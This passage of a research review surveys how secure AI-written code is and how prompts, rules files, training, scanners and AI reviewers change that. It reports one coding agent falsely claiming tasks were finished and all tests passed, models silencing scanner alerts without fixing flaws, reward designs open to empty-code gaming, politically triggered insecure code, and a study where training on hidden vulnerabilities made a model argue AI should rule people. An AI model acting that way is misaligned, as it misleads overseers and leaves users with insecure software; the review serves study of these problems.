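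Models are also too confident in their own code. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) collected 36,000 Python samples from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next, and asked the model after each sample how likely the code was to be secure. GPT-4o-mini's average answer was about 60%, but only 14% of its samples both worked and resisted attack. Depending on the model, between 18% and 38% of all samples failed even though the model had rated them at least 80% likely to be secure.

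Part of this overconfidence comes from how the researchers measured it. They told the models to assume the code worked, but counted broken code as insecure. The models were even worse at predicting whether their code would work, so their overconfidence isn't specific to security.

The problem was worse in larger projects. Siddiq and colleagues gave the models 125 descriptions of known vulnerabilities, along with the surrounding code, and asked for a fix. Between 70% and 83% of the answers were wrong despite high model confidence. All three models are small or old, and confidence may be a better guide to correctness in current flagship models. With models like these, a tool can't rely on the model's confidence to decide which code needs checking.

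A model may leave out the right defence even when its reasoning includes it. *Decalage* (2026) compared the reasoning and code of four small models. When the prompt asked for security, the share of reasoning about input checks, resources and threats more than doubled, but the code changed only in part. Kabanov saw the same pattern in the planning notes of leading models.

### The easiest route through a library

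The same model can write safe code in one language and unsafe code in another. The clearest case is the signed-token task from Santos de Moura and colleagues. A website signs each token with a secret key. The token names the algorithm used to sign it, but a secure program accepts only the algorithm its programmer chose. Among working samples, 73% failed the security test in Go and 71% in C, but only 4% failed in Python, whose library requires the programmer to name the algorithm.

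The insecure samples in Go, C and JavaScript used the right key but accepted any algorithm in the HMAC family. Nearly every Python sample included `algorithms=["HS256"]`, which allows only one algorithm. An attacker would still need the secret key to forge a signature with another HMAC algorithm, so the flaw is less serious than these rates make it seem.

The Python library requires code to name an algorithm, which is a security decision. A program that doesn't name one fails at once, and functional tests catch the error. Programmers whose code ended up in the training data had to name one too. Library design can therefore affect a model through its training data and rewards, as well as through the task at hand.

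Santos de Moura and colleagues found similar differences elsewhere:

- **Loading data from a file:** some formats let a file carry instructions that run when a program loads it. In Python, 80% of working samples were insecure, mostly because they used an unsafe loader that the prompt had already imported. In JavaScript, where the loader is safe by default, none were.
- **Evaluating a formula:** JavaScript did worse here. Python's standard library can parse an expression without running it, but JavaScript's can't, so models mostly used `eval`, which runs whatever the user types.
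- **Unpacking an archive:** a malicious archive can write files outside the intended folder. C and C++ samples copied an example from the prompt that didn't check for this, and Python samples called a convenient built-in function without its filter. Go samples had neither shortcut and mostly included their own check.

Few tasks cover each weakness, but the researchers could trace the flaws to particular functions. They conclude that models take the shortest path the language or the prompt offers, secure or not. This seems to conflict with the experiment in which models didn't copy flaws from an example. That may be because the unsafe loader was part of the task's set-up, so using it looked like following instructions.

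### New flaws from more capable models

Limited capability isn't the only reason models write insecure code, because some weaknesses don't become rarer as models improve. Santos de Moura and colleagues examined a search function that takes both the pattern and the text from the user. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek introduced regular expressions into this function, and with them the risk of endless searches.

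One dangerous pattern is `(a+)+$`, which looks for one or more groups of the letter "a" at the end of a text. A text of thirty a's followed by an exclamation mark doesn't match, because it doesn't end in "a". But many programs try every way of dividing the a's into groups before rejecting the text, and thirty a's can be divided in 2²⁹ ways, or about 537 million. Each extra "a" doubles that number. A visitor who controls both the pattern and the text could tie up a server with fewer than 40 characters.

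Handling more kinds of search could help a program pass functional tests, but Santos de Moura and colleagues leave open whether training favours such general programs.

### Words that should make no difference

Details in a prompt that have nothing to do with the code can also affect its security. The security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, on 50 coding tasks and varied what the prompt said about the customer. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that 19% of the answers were vulnerable when the prompt didn't describe the customer, compared with 27.2% when it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

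The researchers sent each task five times with each description, so the figure for Tibet means about 68 of 250 answers were vulnerable, compared with about 48 at the original rate. They tried 121 descriptions, and some would differ by this much by chance. The stronger evidence is that the effect appeared for several politically sensitive subjects. An AI judge rated the code, and its ratings matched a human's on about 91% of a sample of 85 answers.

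CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to sabotage code. It tentatively suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line also taught it to associate these groups with something bad, and that this affected the code it wrote. Nobody has confirmed this. If the explanation is right, a developer could make a model's code less secure through training that has nothing to do with code, and ordinary benchmarks wouldn't reveal the problem because they don't mention Tibet.

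### Which causes a tool maker can change

A company that trains its own models controls the training data and the rewards. It can also decide what a model should assume when a request doesn't mention security, and compare each new version with the last to catch flaws like the slow search. A company that builds its product on someone else's model can't retrain it, but it can add instructions, supply safer code for the model to work from and check the output.

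Maintainers decide how their libraries work, so the maker of a code generator cannot force a Go library to require a named algorithm, although it can train or instruct its model to name one anyway. The model is therefore more responsible for a flaw when it picks an unsafe option over an existing safe one, as with the Python file loader, than when it has to write the whole defence itself.

Some security decisions depend on facts that only the user knows and a short request leaves out, such as whether strangers will be able to reach the program or whether a teacher wants the insecure version for a lesson. In those cases, a tool can prompt the user for the missing facts or generate code on the assumption that the program will face attackers. But many of the most persistent flaws don't depend on such facts. For example, removing line breaks from a log message takes one line of code and suits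 nearly every user who asks for a log.

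## How much do security instructions and security training help?

A tool maker can make a model's code safer by adding instructions to the prompt, such as a reminder to treat visitors' messages as hostile, or by training the model further so that it needs no reminder. Both methods help, but neither comes close to removing the flaws. On a demanding test of web applications, one general reminder about security raised the share of Claude Opus 4.5's answers that were both working and secure from 56% to 66%. Further training has improved smaller models' results by 2 to 15 points in most tests. Both methods can also stop programs from working, which a test of security alone won't detect.

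### Reminders in the prompt

The best evidence on reminders comes from BaxBench, a benchmark that Vero and colleagues introduced in 2025. In each of its 392 tasks, a model has to write a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server and handles visitors' data. The tasks combine 28 scenarios, such as a service where people register and log in, with 14 frameworks (toolkits for writing such applications) in six programming languages.

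For each task, the model receives a formal description of the requests the application must accept and the responses it must return. The benchmark then runs the finished application in an isolated environment, sends it ordinary requests to check that it works, and attacks it. Each scenario has one to four security tests, and the full set of tests covers 13 types of weakness. Santos de Moura and colleagues note that in the original experiments, the attacks succeeded against around half of the applications that worked.

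Vero and colleagues tried three prompts. The first doesn't mention security, the second adds a generic reminder to follow security best practices, and the third gives specific instructions for avoiding every weakness that the scenario's tests check for. They call the third prompt unrealistic, because a developer would have to foresee every attack, and they use it to estimate the most that prompting could achieve.

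Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, gives the leaderboard's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as of 4 October 2026. Out of every 100 tasks, the results were:

| Prompt | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure | Doesn't work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 56 | 30 | 14 |
| Generic reminder | 66 | 19 | 15 |
| Specific reminder | 69 | 12 | 19 |

The generic reminder reduced the number of insecure applications by more than a third and broke very few. That is a good result for one sentence, and a tool maker could add it to the tool's hidden instructions to protect users who never think about security.

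The specific reminder led to six or seven fewer insecure applications per 100 than the generic one, but only two or three more secure ones. The rest of the difference was applications that didn't work.

Opus 4.5 is about a year old, and its scores are hard to compare with those of other models because BaxBench results depend on how researchers run the test. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran the newer GPT-5.6 Sol through a simple agent program and got working applications in 58% of tasks, against 86% for Opus 4.5 on the leaderboard. When Farinha reran Opus 4.5 with a single Python framework, the specific reminder raised the share of working and secure applications by 21 points instead of 12.

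Reminders can also worsen results on tasks where security hardly matters. According to *SecPI*, asking for secure code lowered the scores of two OpenAI reasoning models on LiveCodeBench, a collection of ordinary programming problems, by about six points for o3 and four for o4-mini. A hidden reminder applies to every request, so a tool maker would have to weigh this loss against the gain on risky tasks. That gain is uneven, since a security instruction barely helped with the memory flaws that Blain and Noiseux studied.

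### Choosing what to warn about

Security reminders that list specific weaknesses need to list relevant ones. Xu and colleagues got far fewer safe answers when they listed random weaknesses instead.

Somebody therefore has to pick the warnings for each task without knowing what an attacker will try. Farinha automated this with a manual of security requirements and a program that selects the relevant ones based on the task's text. The coding model receives them before it writes any code. Farinha wrote the manual and designed the program, so this is a test of the author's own product.

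In the first experiment, Claude Code attempted 59 short Python tasks. With the security requirements, the share of tasks that passed every security test rose from 44% to 78%. Claude Code went from passing none of the 9 tests for log injection, a flaw that models almost never avoid unprompted, to passing all 9. But the share of tasks that passed every functional test fell from 42% to 34%. The number of tasks that passed every test of both kinds rose from 12 to 18, but this difference could be due to chance.

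GPT-4o graded most of these results, and it was unreliable. In two tasks it marked every security test as passed even though the code had not run. Another task was to compute a number in the Fibonacci sequence, and the test input was a position extremely far along the sequence. GPT-4o passed both versions of the code, although the one written with the requirements rejected the input immediately and the other ran until the test program stopped it after 60 seconds.

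The second experiment used BaxBench, which tests security with real attacks. Without the requirements, Opus 4.5 produced 26 working applications in 28 attempts, of which 17 were secure. With them, it produced 21, of which 18 were secure. The insecure share of working code fell from 35% to 14%, but only one more application was both working and secure.

Six applications worked without the requirements but failed with them. Two had ordinary programming errors, and the other four were stricter than the tests allowed. One of these four required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test registers a user with the password "pass1". Another would not start because the benchmark's secret key was only 11 characters long.

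Many users would prefer the stricter version, so part of the measured conflict between function and security comes from the tests. Farinha checked this by taking the code that Claude Code had written for BaxBench and rerunning it with realistic passwords, keys and card numbers. In one framework, 20 applications were then both working and secure with the requirements, compared with 17 without them. In another, the number was 19 in both cases. Farinha chose the new values after seeing the first results, which makes this weaker evidence than a planned test.

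Some of the strictness would annoy real users, though. One login page rejected any request with an unexpected field, which would have broken programs that had always sent an extra one.

The selected requirements also had gaps. In one scenario, the selection program returned 41 requirements, but none dealt with slow regular expressions, so the application was vulnerable to that attack. The text was also long, at 45,000 to 76,000 characters, and in 41 of the 59 Python tasks Claude Code saved it to a file and read only part of it.

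### Vague requests and unsafe ones

Real requests are often less clear or less safe than benchmark prompts. In *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,700 prompts for three situations. Some requests were vague, such as "implement a login API", some didn't say where the program would run, and others asked for something unsafe, such as switching off the check that a website is genuine. Half of the prompts included extra security guidance.

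All eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote vulnerable code more than 56% of the time without the guidance. The rate was 66% for vague requests and 52% for unsafe ones. Experts labelled the answers with help from static analysis and GPT-5.

The 56% does not quite measure default behaviour. In the example Ma and colleagues print, even the prompt without guidance asks for secure code, and the guidance adds a list of Python-specific dangers. If the other prompts follow this pattern, the experiment mainly compares a general request for secure code with a detailed one.

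The guidance reduced the rate of vulnerable code by between 37% (Qwen3-4B) and 45% (Claude Sonnet 4). Ma and colleagues don't specify whether these are relative reductions or percentage points. If a model's rate started at 60%, a relative reduction of 45% would bring it to 33%, while a drop of 45 points would bring it to 15%.

Their other figures suggest that the reductions are relative. For unsafe requests, the net improvement was only 12 percentage points. If every model had improved by at least 37 points on average, the rate in the other two situations would have had to fall by about 50 points, from at most 66% to around 16%. That is possible, but a relative reduction fits the figures much more easily.

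Ma and colleagues also warn that guidance can backfire, but their evidence for this is weak. For unsafe requests, up to 19% of answers were secure without the guidance and vulnerable with it. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so some would go from secure to vulnerable even if the guidance did no harm. Of these answers, 48% were secure without the guidance and about 40% were vulnerable with it. If the two answers to each request were independent, 48% × 40%, or 19%, would go from secure to vulnerable by chance. The small net improvement does show that guidance helps only a little when a user asks for something unsafe.

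### Rules files

People who use coding agents can write their instructions once, in a rules file that the agent reads at the start of every session. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study of 2,303 such files, which found that only 14.8% contained anything about security. Ready-made security rules are also available. Cisco's Project CodeGuard is an open-source collection of rules that works with several coding agents, and OpenSSF (2025) published a guide with sample text to copy.

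OpenSSF's sample instructions tell the agent to check the format and length of user input, keep passwords out of the code and use well-known libraries for encryption, among dozens of other things. The guide advises against pasting in all of them, because irrelevant rules can lead the model to write unnecessary or even incorrect code to prevent attacks that can't happen. The guide also recommends a second step, asking the model to find problems in its answer and then fix them. It does not recommend telling the model to act as a security expert, because some experiments found that this made the results worse. OpenSSF says its advice is based on expert opinion and the literature, and invites others to test it.

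Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested four coding agents with and without a 278-word rules file. The agents worked on small projects for payments, insurance claims, scheduling and access control. Automatic checkers flagged 31 possible bugs in their code. Dhuri reviewed each one without knowing whether the agent had the file, and all 31 were false alarms. The agents introduced no bugs of the kinds the checkers covered, with or without the file, so the experiment could not have shown any benefit from it.

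With the rules, the share of hidden functional tests that the code passed fell from 98.2% to 90.9%, almost entirely because of one agent. OpenAI's Codex CLI fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three moved by less than 2.5 points. Two of the rules conflicted. One was to do exactly what the task asked, and the other was to add idempotency keys, labels that let a server recognise a repeated request, so that a customer who clicks "Pay" twice is charged once. The tasks didn't ask for these keys, but Codex CLI wrote code that required them.

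In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex CLI reported that the task was finished and all tests passed, but the code failed more than half of the hidden tests. It had run only its own tests, which were based on its reading of the rules. These steps came from just four projects, and later steps built on earlier ones, so the mistake may be much rarer than 11 in 36 suggests.

A harmful rules file may also have little effect. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) tested rules files that told agents to leave out defensive checks in 36 C and C++ tasks. The share of secure answers changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern.

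Practitioners have also learned not to depend on instructions alone. *The VibeSec Reckoning* (Koul, Moss and colleagues, 2026) describes a marketing project at the consultancy Thoughtworks where an AI tool suggested making a store of unreleased brand material public. The tool offered a safe alternative only after someone firmly refused. The team now loads a file of security rules into every session, but backs it up with automatic checks that can block a release.

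The hidden instructions of commercial tools are harder to study because outsiders can't easily switch them off. Farinha's experiment gives some idea of how vulnerable the code remains with such instructions in place. Claude Code used its own instructions in every run. Without the added requirements, attacks still succeeded against 30% of its working applications in one framework and 25% in the other.

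### Training on pairs of programs

Security instructions take up space in every prompt, and a model can misinterpret them. Security training changes the model itself, so users get its effect on every request without doing anything.

The earliest methods used pairs of programs, one with a flaw and one without. Public projects supply many such pairs, because each time a developer fixes a vulnerability, the project's history keeps the code from before and after. The two versions are usually almost identical, and training concentrates on the places where they differ. A simple form of the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible, is:

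```
loss = − Σ log P(safe token) − Σ log(1 − P(unsafe token))
```

A token is a word or part of a word, P is the probability the model gives it, and the sums cover only the tokens that differ between the two versions. The loss shrinks as the model gives more probability to safe tokens and less to unsafe ones. In the logging function, the two versions differ only in the line that removes line breaks, so the model would learn to write that line. In a database query, it would learn to pass the username separately instead of inserting it into the query.

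SVEN, which He and Vechev introduced in 2023, used pairs like these to train a small set of numbers that are placed in front of each prompt and steer the model towards safe code. The model itself stayed unchanged. With SVEN, the share of secure programs from a small model called CodeGen rose from 59% to 92%. SafeCoder, which He, Vero and colleagues introduced in 2024, trained the model itself, mixing the pairs with ordinary examples of following instructions so that the model would keep its other skills.

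Both teams tested security on one set of tasks and whether the code worked on another, which can hide a drop in how well the code works on the security tasks. Peng and colleagues found such a drop when they ran both kinds of test on the same tasks with CodeLlama 7B.

Preference training also uses pairs of answers to a task, and the model learns to favour the better answer in each pair. If the better answer is always the more secure one, the comparison doesn't train the model to keep the program working. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier training methods often lowered a combined score for safety and working code by 14% to 54% compared with the untrained model.

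### Training a model to think about security

*SecPI* teaches models that reason before answering to include security in that reasoning. A small model first searches an ordinary collection of programming exercises and selects 1,327 tasks where a security flaw is possible. A stronger model, DeepSeek R1, then solves each task under a detailed instruction to list the weaknesses that might apply, draft the code and revise it. Finally, the researchers train another model on the tasks, reasoning and solutions, but leave out the instruction. The trained model then goes through the same checks on ordinary requests without being told to.

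For QwQ 32B, an open-weight model, the share of answers that both worked and were secure rose from 48% to 62% on CWEval and from 18% to 22% on BaxBench. The whole process cost less than $100. Across four models, that share rose by an average of 9 points on CWEval, while the share of working answers that were secure rose by 23 points. Some answers probably stopped working, because the second gain is so much larger than the first. On ordinary programming problems, the change in scores ranged from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 2.

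The training also helped with weaknesses it had not covered. Training QwQ only on injection flaws, such as SQL injection, raised its rate of working and secure code on memory-related tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The gain was larger when the model was trained on memory flaws and tested on injection. Training on Python alone also improved results in other languages. The model had evidently learned to check for security problems in general, as well as how to fix specific ones.

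### Why code that does nothing looks safe

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the score measures only security, an empty function would get the highest score, just as it passes a benchmark's security tests, and training would teach the model to write empty functions.

Wu and colleagues designed their reward to prevent this. A model that they trained to detect vulnerabilities gives each answer 2 points if it looks safe and 0 if it doesn't. The answer then earns or loses points for its length compared with what the untrained model wrote for the same task:

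| Answer | Safety | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, similar length | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Vulnerable, similar length | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty | 2 | −2 | 0 |

An answer counts as similar in length if it's at most 30% shorter or 50% longer, which leaves room for the extra checks that most fixes need. The reward is also higher for code with a similar structure to the original.

With this reward, the share of safe answers rose by 11% to 16%, and the combined score for safety and function rose by about 10%. But checking length and structure is a poor substitute for running the code, since a program can pass both checks and still fail. The detector also makes mistakes. On average, in tests on known vulnerabilities, it caught 81% of the vulnerable samples, but only 59% of the samples it flagged were vulnerable.

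Farinha's experiment with BaxBench had a milder version of the same problem. The login page that rejected unexpected fields also blocked one of the attacks, because the attacker's program had to log in first, so the benchmark recorded no result for that test. With the added requirements, ten of the 28 applications lacked a full security result, compared with five without them.

### Rewards from real tests

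Running the code gives a better training signal. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, used functional and security tests to train a coding agent based on Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 35B. They first compared Qwen with a safer agent, GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that both solved, Qwen was less than half as likely to plan for the relevant security risk or test for it.

The researchers therefore started with 1,648 worked examples. Most showed an agent writing code, but 95 showed it working out the unstated security requirements and 110 showed it writing security tests. When the researchers used only examples of secure solutions instead of this mixture, the agent got better at writing working code on one set of tasks, but the share that was also secure fell from 13% to 9%.

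Reinforcement learning came next. The agent tried each task eight times and received a reward for each attempt:

- −1 if it produced no change to the code
- −0.75 if the change could not be applied
- −0.5 if the code failed both the functional and the security tests
- 0.5 if it passed only the functional tests
- 1 if it passed both

Training then scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If six attempts work but are insecure, and two work and are secure, the insecure attempts score about −0.6 and the secure ones +1.7, so training moves the model towards the secure solution. If seven attempts fail both kinds of test and one works but is insecure, that insecure attempt scores +2.6, and training makes it more likely. A weak model can therefore learn to write working, insecure code before it learns to write secure code.

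For tasks where the agent seldom succeeded, Wang and colleagues tried another method, running the same model once with a hint about the vulnerability and once without. They then trained the version without the hint to choose each token more as the version with the hint would have. This gives the agent useful feedback even if none of its attempts passes the security tests.

The table shows the more successful method for each set of tasks, which makes the results look slightly better than they are. The last two rows cover only tasks involving weaknesses that were absent from the training data.

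| Tasks | Method | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New web applications (AutoBaxBench) | Rewards | 34% → 51% | 18% → 34% | 45% → 33% |
| Features in existing projects (PatchEval-Gen) | Hints | 58% → 60% | 13% → 15% | 77% → 74% |
| New web applications, untrained weaknesses (BaxBench) | Rewards | 31% → 39% | 11% → 18% | 66% → 55% |
| Features in existing projects, untrained weaknesses (SusVibes) | Hints | 21% → 38% | 8% → 19% | 63% → 50% |

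Here the agent got better at security and could still write working code. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing ordinary bugs, rose from 61% to between 63% and 65%. The security gains carried over to new weaknesses, including log injection, one of the three in the BaxBench row. However, the numbers behind the last row are small. The agent went from 6 secure solutions in 78 tasks to 15.

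On PatchEval-Gen, whose tasks involve existing projects, about three quarters of the working solutions were still insecure after training. Only about 15% of the agent's attempts on these tasks earned the full reward during training, compared with 30% on the new web applications, so it had fewer successes to learn from. A more capable model would succeed more often and might learn faster, but Wang and colleagues didn't train one.

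### What insecure examples can do to a model

Training a model on insecure code can also change how it behaves outside programming. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the answer contained an undisclosed vulnerability. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending dangerous acts or arguing that AI should rule over people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

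The same vulnerable answers didn't lead to this behaviour when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. Methods like SafeCoder also show the model insecure code, but they train it to avoid that code, so the experiment doesn't suggest that these methods are dangerous. It does give tool makers another reason to keep unlabelled vulnerabilities out of the examples they want a model to imitate.

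Removing material about hacking from the training data to prevent misuse might lead a model to write less secure code, because a model needs some idea of how an attack works to plan a defence against it. Running a security benchmark on models trained with and without this material would show whether this happens.

### What tool makers reveal

Nearly all of this training research uses open-weight models, because outsiders can't freely retrain the models behind most commercial tools. Some large companies support the work. Amazon ran the 2025 competition won by PurpCode, a model trained with reinforcement learning on 78,000 security examples. Researchers at Microsoft, which sells code generators, helped develop SecureVibe, but their paper describes a training method, not a Microsoft product.

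Most developers don't disclose what they reward in training, so a buyer can't tell whether a model's security score improved because of deliberate security training or because the model became more capable in general. If the developer rewards only working code, the next version could lose the improvement without the developer knowing. A developer that includes security tests in its reward has a reason to notice when a new model starts to fail them.

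## What can automatic checks, safer libraries and hosting platforms add?

Security training and reminders leave many flaws in place, so tool makers and hosting companies also check code after the model writes it. Scanners and AI reviewers catch some of the remaining flaws, but they take time and money, and repairs sometimes break working programs. Safer languages and libraries can prevent whole types of flaw, but they can't determine who should be allowed to see which data. Mistakes about this access were the most common problem in the vibe-coded applications Deng and colleagues audited.

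### Filters and scanners

*GitHub Copilot Update* (Bartolo, 2023) describes an early check of this kind, a vulnerability filter that GitHub added to Copilot's autocomplete. The filter used a language model to imitate a static analyser, so it could check half-written code while the programmer typed. According to GitHub, it looked mainly for passwords written into the code, SQL injection and path injection, where an attacker chooses which file the program opens. When it found a flaw, it blocked the suggestion and Copilot offered another. GitHub did not say in its announcement how many flaws the filter caught or how many safe suggestions it blocked.

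Coding agents allow time for slower checks, because they finish a whole change before anyone looks at it. According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026), Copilot's agent checks its own work by running the project's tests and CodeQL, searching for leaked keys, comparing newly added packages with a database of known vulnerabilities, and getting a review from a separate AI tool. If these checks find a problem, the agent tries to fix it before asking a person to review the change.

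In June 2026, GitHub extended the scans to Claude and Codex agents working on its site. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) credits the scans with preventing "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities" since October 2025. That is a small number for a site where agents opened 110 million pull requests in September 2026 alone, even though the scans covered only Copilot's own agent until June. We can't calculate a rate without knowing how many changes GitHub scanned.

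### Scan, repair and scan again

These checks work as a loop in which the model writes code, a scanner reports suspicious lines, the model rewrites them, and the scanner runs again. For the logging function that let visitors forge entries, CodeQL could report that a visitor's message reaches the log unchanged, and the model would add the missing line. A loop that used only Bandit, which has no such check, would leave the function unchanged.

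*Securing AI-Generated Code* tested such a loop with four Claude models, each attempting 26 Python tasks ten times. CodeQL and Bandit scanned every program, a second AI model reviewed it, and the first model then rewrote it using both sets of findings. Scanner findings per program fell by 57%, and the share of programs with no findings rose from about 42% to 69%. When the model got only the AI review, findings fell by 42%. Between 15% and 22% of the rewrites, depending on the model and set-up, introduced a type of finding absent from the first scan. Sonnet 4.6 had the cleanest code after repairs, although Opus 4.8 wrote the cleanest first drafts.

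The same scanners supplied the feedback and the final score, so the models may partly have learned to write code that avoids alerts. Nobody tested whether the repaired programs still worked. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, cites research in which relying on scanners alone overstated security by 7 to 21 times, and 37% to 60% of the "secure" outputs didn't work.

Lunghi and colleagues avoided both problems by testing whether the code worked and judging its security independently of the scanners. They also tried a version of the loop that requires less generated text, in which the analyser Semgrep runs after every line. When Semgrep raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and some advice to the prompt, and lets the model continue from there. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on two benchmarks, and its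 last column compares how much text the model had to generate.

| Method | RiskyPy: works | RiskyPy: works and is secure | BaxBench: works | BaxBench: works and is secure | Text generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 96.3% | 52.5% | 65.9% | 38.9% | 1× |
| Semgrep alerts while writing | 82.2% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 28.6% | 0.9–1.7× |
| Repair afterwards, with Semgrep | 71.7% | 61.6% | 44.0% | 24.6% | 2.7–8.5× |
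| Repair afterwards, with Bandit | 77.6% | 66.2% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 6.5–9.8× |
| Model criticises its own code, no scanner | 89.5% | 63.5% | 65.1% | 37.7% | 14.1–18.3× |

On RiskyPy, a set of tasks chosen because they set off scanners, showing the model scanner alerts as it wrote code raised the share of secure, working programs by 12 percentage points. The model did almost as well by criticising its own code without a scanner, but it had to generate about ten times as much text. The alerts increased the average time per program from 2 seconds to about 19, because the scanner ran so often.

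On BaxBench, scanner alerts led models to break web applications. A web application has to listen for connections from other machines, and the benchmark's instructions require this. The scanner Semgrep flags it because a program that only its own machine can reach is safer. The researchers told the three models they tested to ignore advice that conflicted with the task, but in 79 of 83 cases the models followed the alert and made the application unreachable from other machines. A programmer might not notice until the application went online, because it would still respond on the programmer's own machine.

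Getting rid of the scanner's alerts was also much easier than making the code secure. When DeepSeek was shown alerts during writing, the share of its RiskyPy programs that worked and raised no alerts rose from 10% to 57%, compared with a gain of 12 points in the independent assessment. Some of the original alerts were false alarms, and some programs no longer raised alerts but were still insecure.

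A weaker model may not be able to fix a flaw even when the alert is correct. Removing `eval`, a function that runs any text it receives as code, usually means rewriting the code around it. When Semgrep flagged `eval`, DeepSeek produced a working and secure program in 21 of 33 cases and broke none. The older Qwen2.5-72B did so in 2 of 63 cases and broke 23 programs. Neither Qwen model improved significantly with any of the methods on any benchmark.

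A loop can reject bad repairs if it tests them. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes CodeCureAgent, which accepts a repair only if the project still builds and passes its tests, the original warning is gone, and no new warnings have appeared. The tests protect only the behaviour they cover, and a vibe-coded project may have few tests or none.

The loop also can't fix flaws that the scanner doesn't report. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) checked 1,080 AI-written samples by hand and found 61% secure. CodeQL labelled 80% secure. Its labels were correct for 61% of all the samples, the same accuracy as labelling every sample secure.

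### A second AI model as reviewer

AI reviewers can look for flaws that no scanner rule describes. They can also find flaws in code that the same model wrote, as when Blain and Noiseux had models review their own flawed programs. In a security review, security is the model's whole task, whereas a request for a function directs it towards making the function work. The reviewer also has the finished code, so it can follow a visitor's message from the web page to the log, while the model writing that code would have had to anticipate the danger.

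Some products add further steps. OpenAI's *Codex Security* first builds a threat model, which describes where attackers could get in and what data needs protection. Users can edit this model. The tool then searches the project for flaws, tries to reproduce each one in an isolated environment and proposes a fix for a person to approve. Anthropic's *Claude Security* also has an editable threat model, and it challenges each finding in a further check before showing it to anyone.

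Anthropic released an earlier version, Claude Code Security, in February 2026. CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, a think-tank commentary, repeats a report that developers using the tool found over 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software that experts had missed for decades. We can't tell from this count how many flaws the tool missed or how many of its warnings were false.

The best independent evidence on missed flaws comes from *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The study tested AI agents on 265 real changes to Firefox, OpenSSL and seven other large projects in C, C++ and Rust. Each change had introduced a vulnerability that someone later found and fixed. The agents reviewed the changes without any hint of the flaw, and got credit only if they explained its cause correctly. The table shows some of the results, with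 the average cost and time per review.

| Reviewer | Flaws found | Cost | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | $3.20 | 12.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | $0.60 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | $0.44 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | $0.74 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex Security | 47.5% | $3.74 | 7.3 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | $3.33 | 11.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol did worse with Codex Security, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Yang and colleagues ran Codex Security as a plugin that only reads the code change, so the result may not apply to the cloud product, which also tries to reproduce each flaw. Anthropic's standalone review program, Defending Code, raised Opus 5.5's score by 7.7 points at about ten times the typical cost. It found six flaws that all the ordinary reviewers had missed, but each of the six reports containing those flaws listed more than a dozen findings for a developer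 to read.

In 68% of the misses, the reviewer reported a problem in the right file but got the cause wrong. For example, a nine-line change to the networking tool curl left a request pointing at memory that the program would later release and might reuse. Four of the eight models instead described a memory leak, where the program never releases the memory. A developer who acted on that diagnosis could make the real flaw worse by releasing the memory sooner.

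Using several reviewers helps up to a point. Three of the leading models together found about nine in ten flaws, but all eight still missed 23, far more than they would have missed if their mistakes were independent. Models from different companies evidently share some blind spots. A reviewer from the same company as the code generator might share more of them, but this experiment can't show that because it used historical changes to established projects.

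We know less about false alarms. Yang and colleagues also had the models review a version of each change with the known flaw repaired, but didn't check whether the other problems the models reported were real. The false alarm rate matters because most changes are harmless. Suppose 5% of changes are vulnerable, and a reviewer flags 75% of those along with 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 changes, it would flag about 38 vulnerable ones and 95 safe ones, so roughly seven in ten warnings would be false.

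The 10% in this example may be optimistic. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed correct and incorrect code written by other models. The lenient reviewers, including all four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the incorrect code. The strict ones, all from OpenAI, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The errors came from wrong assumptions, which may be harder to spot than ordinary security flaws.

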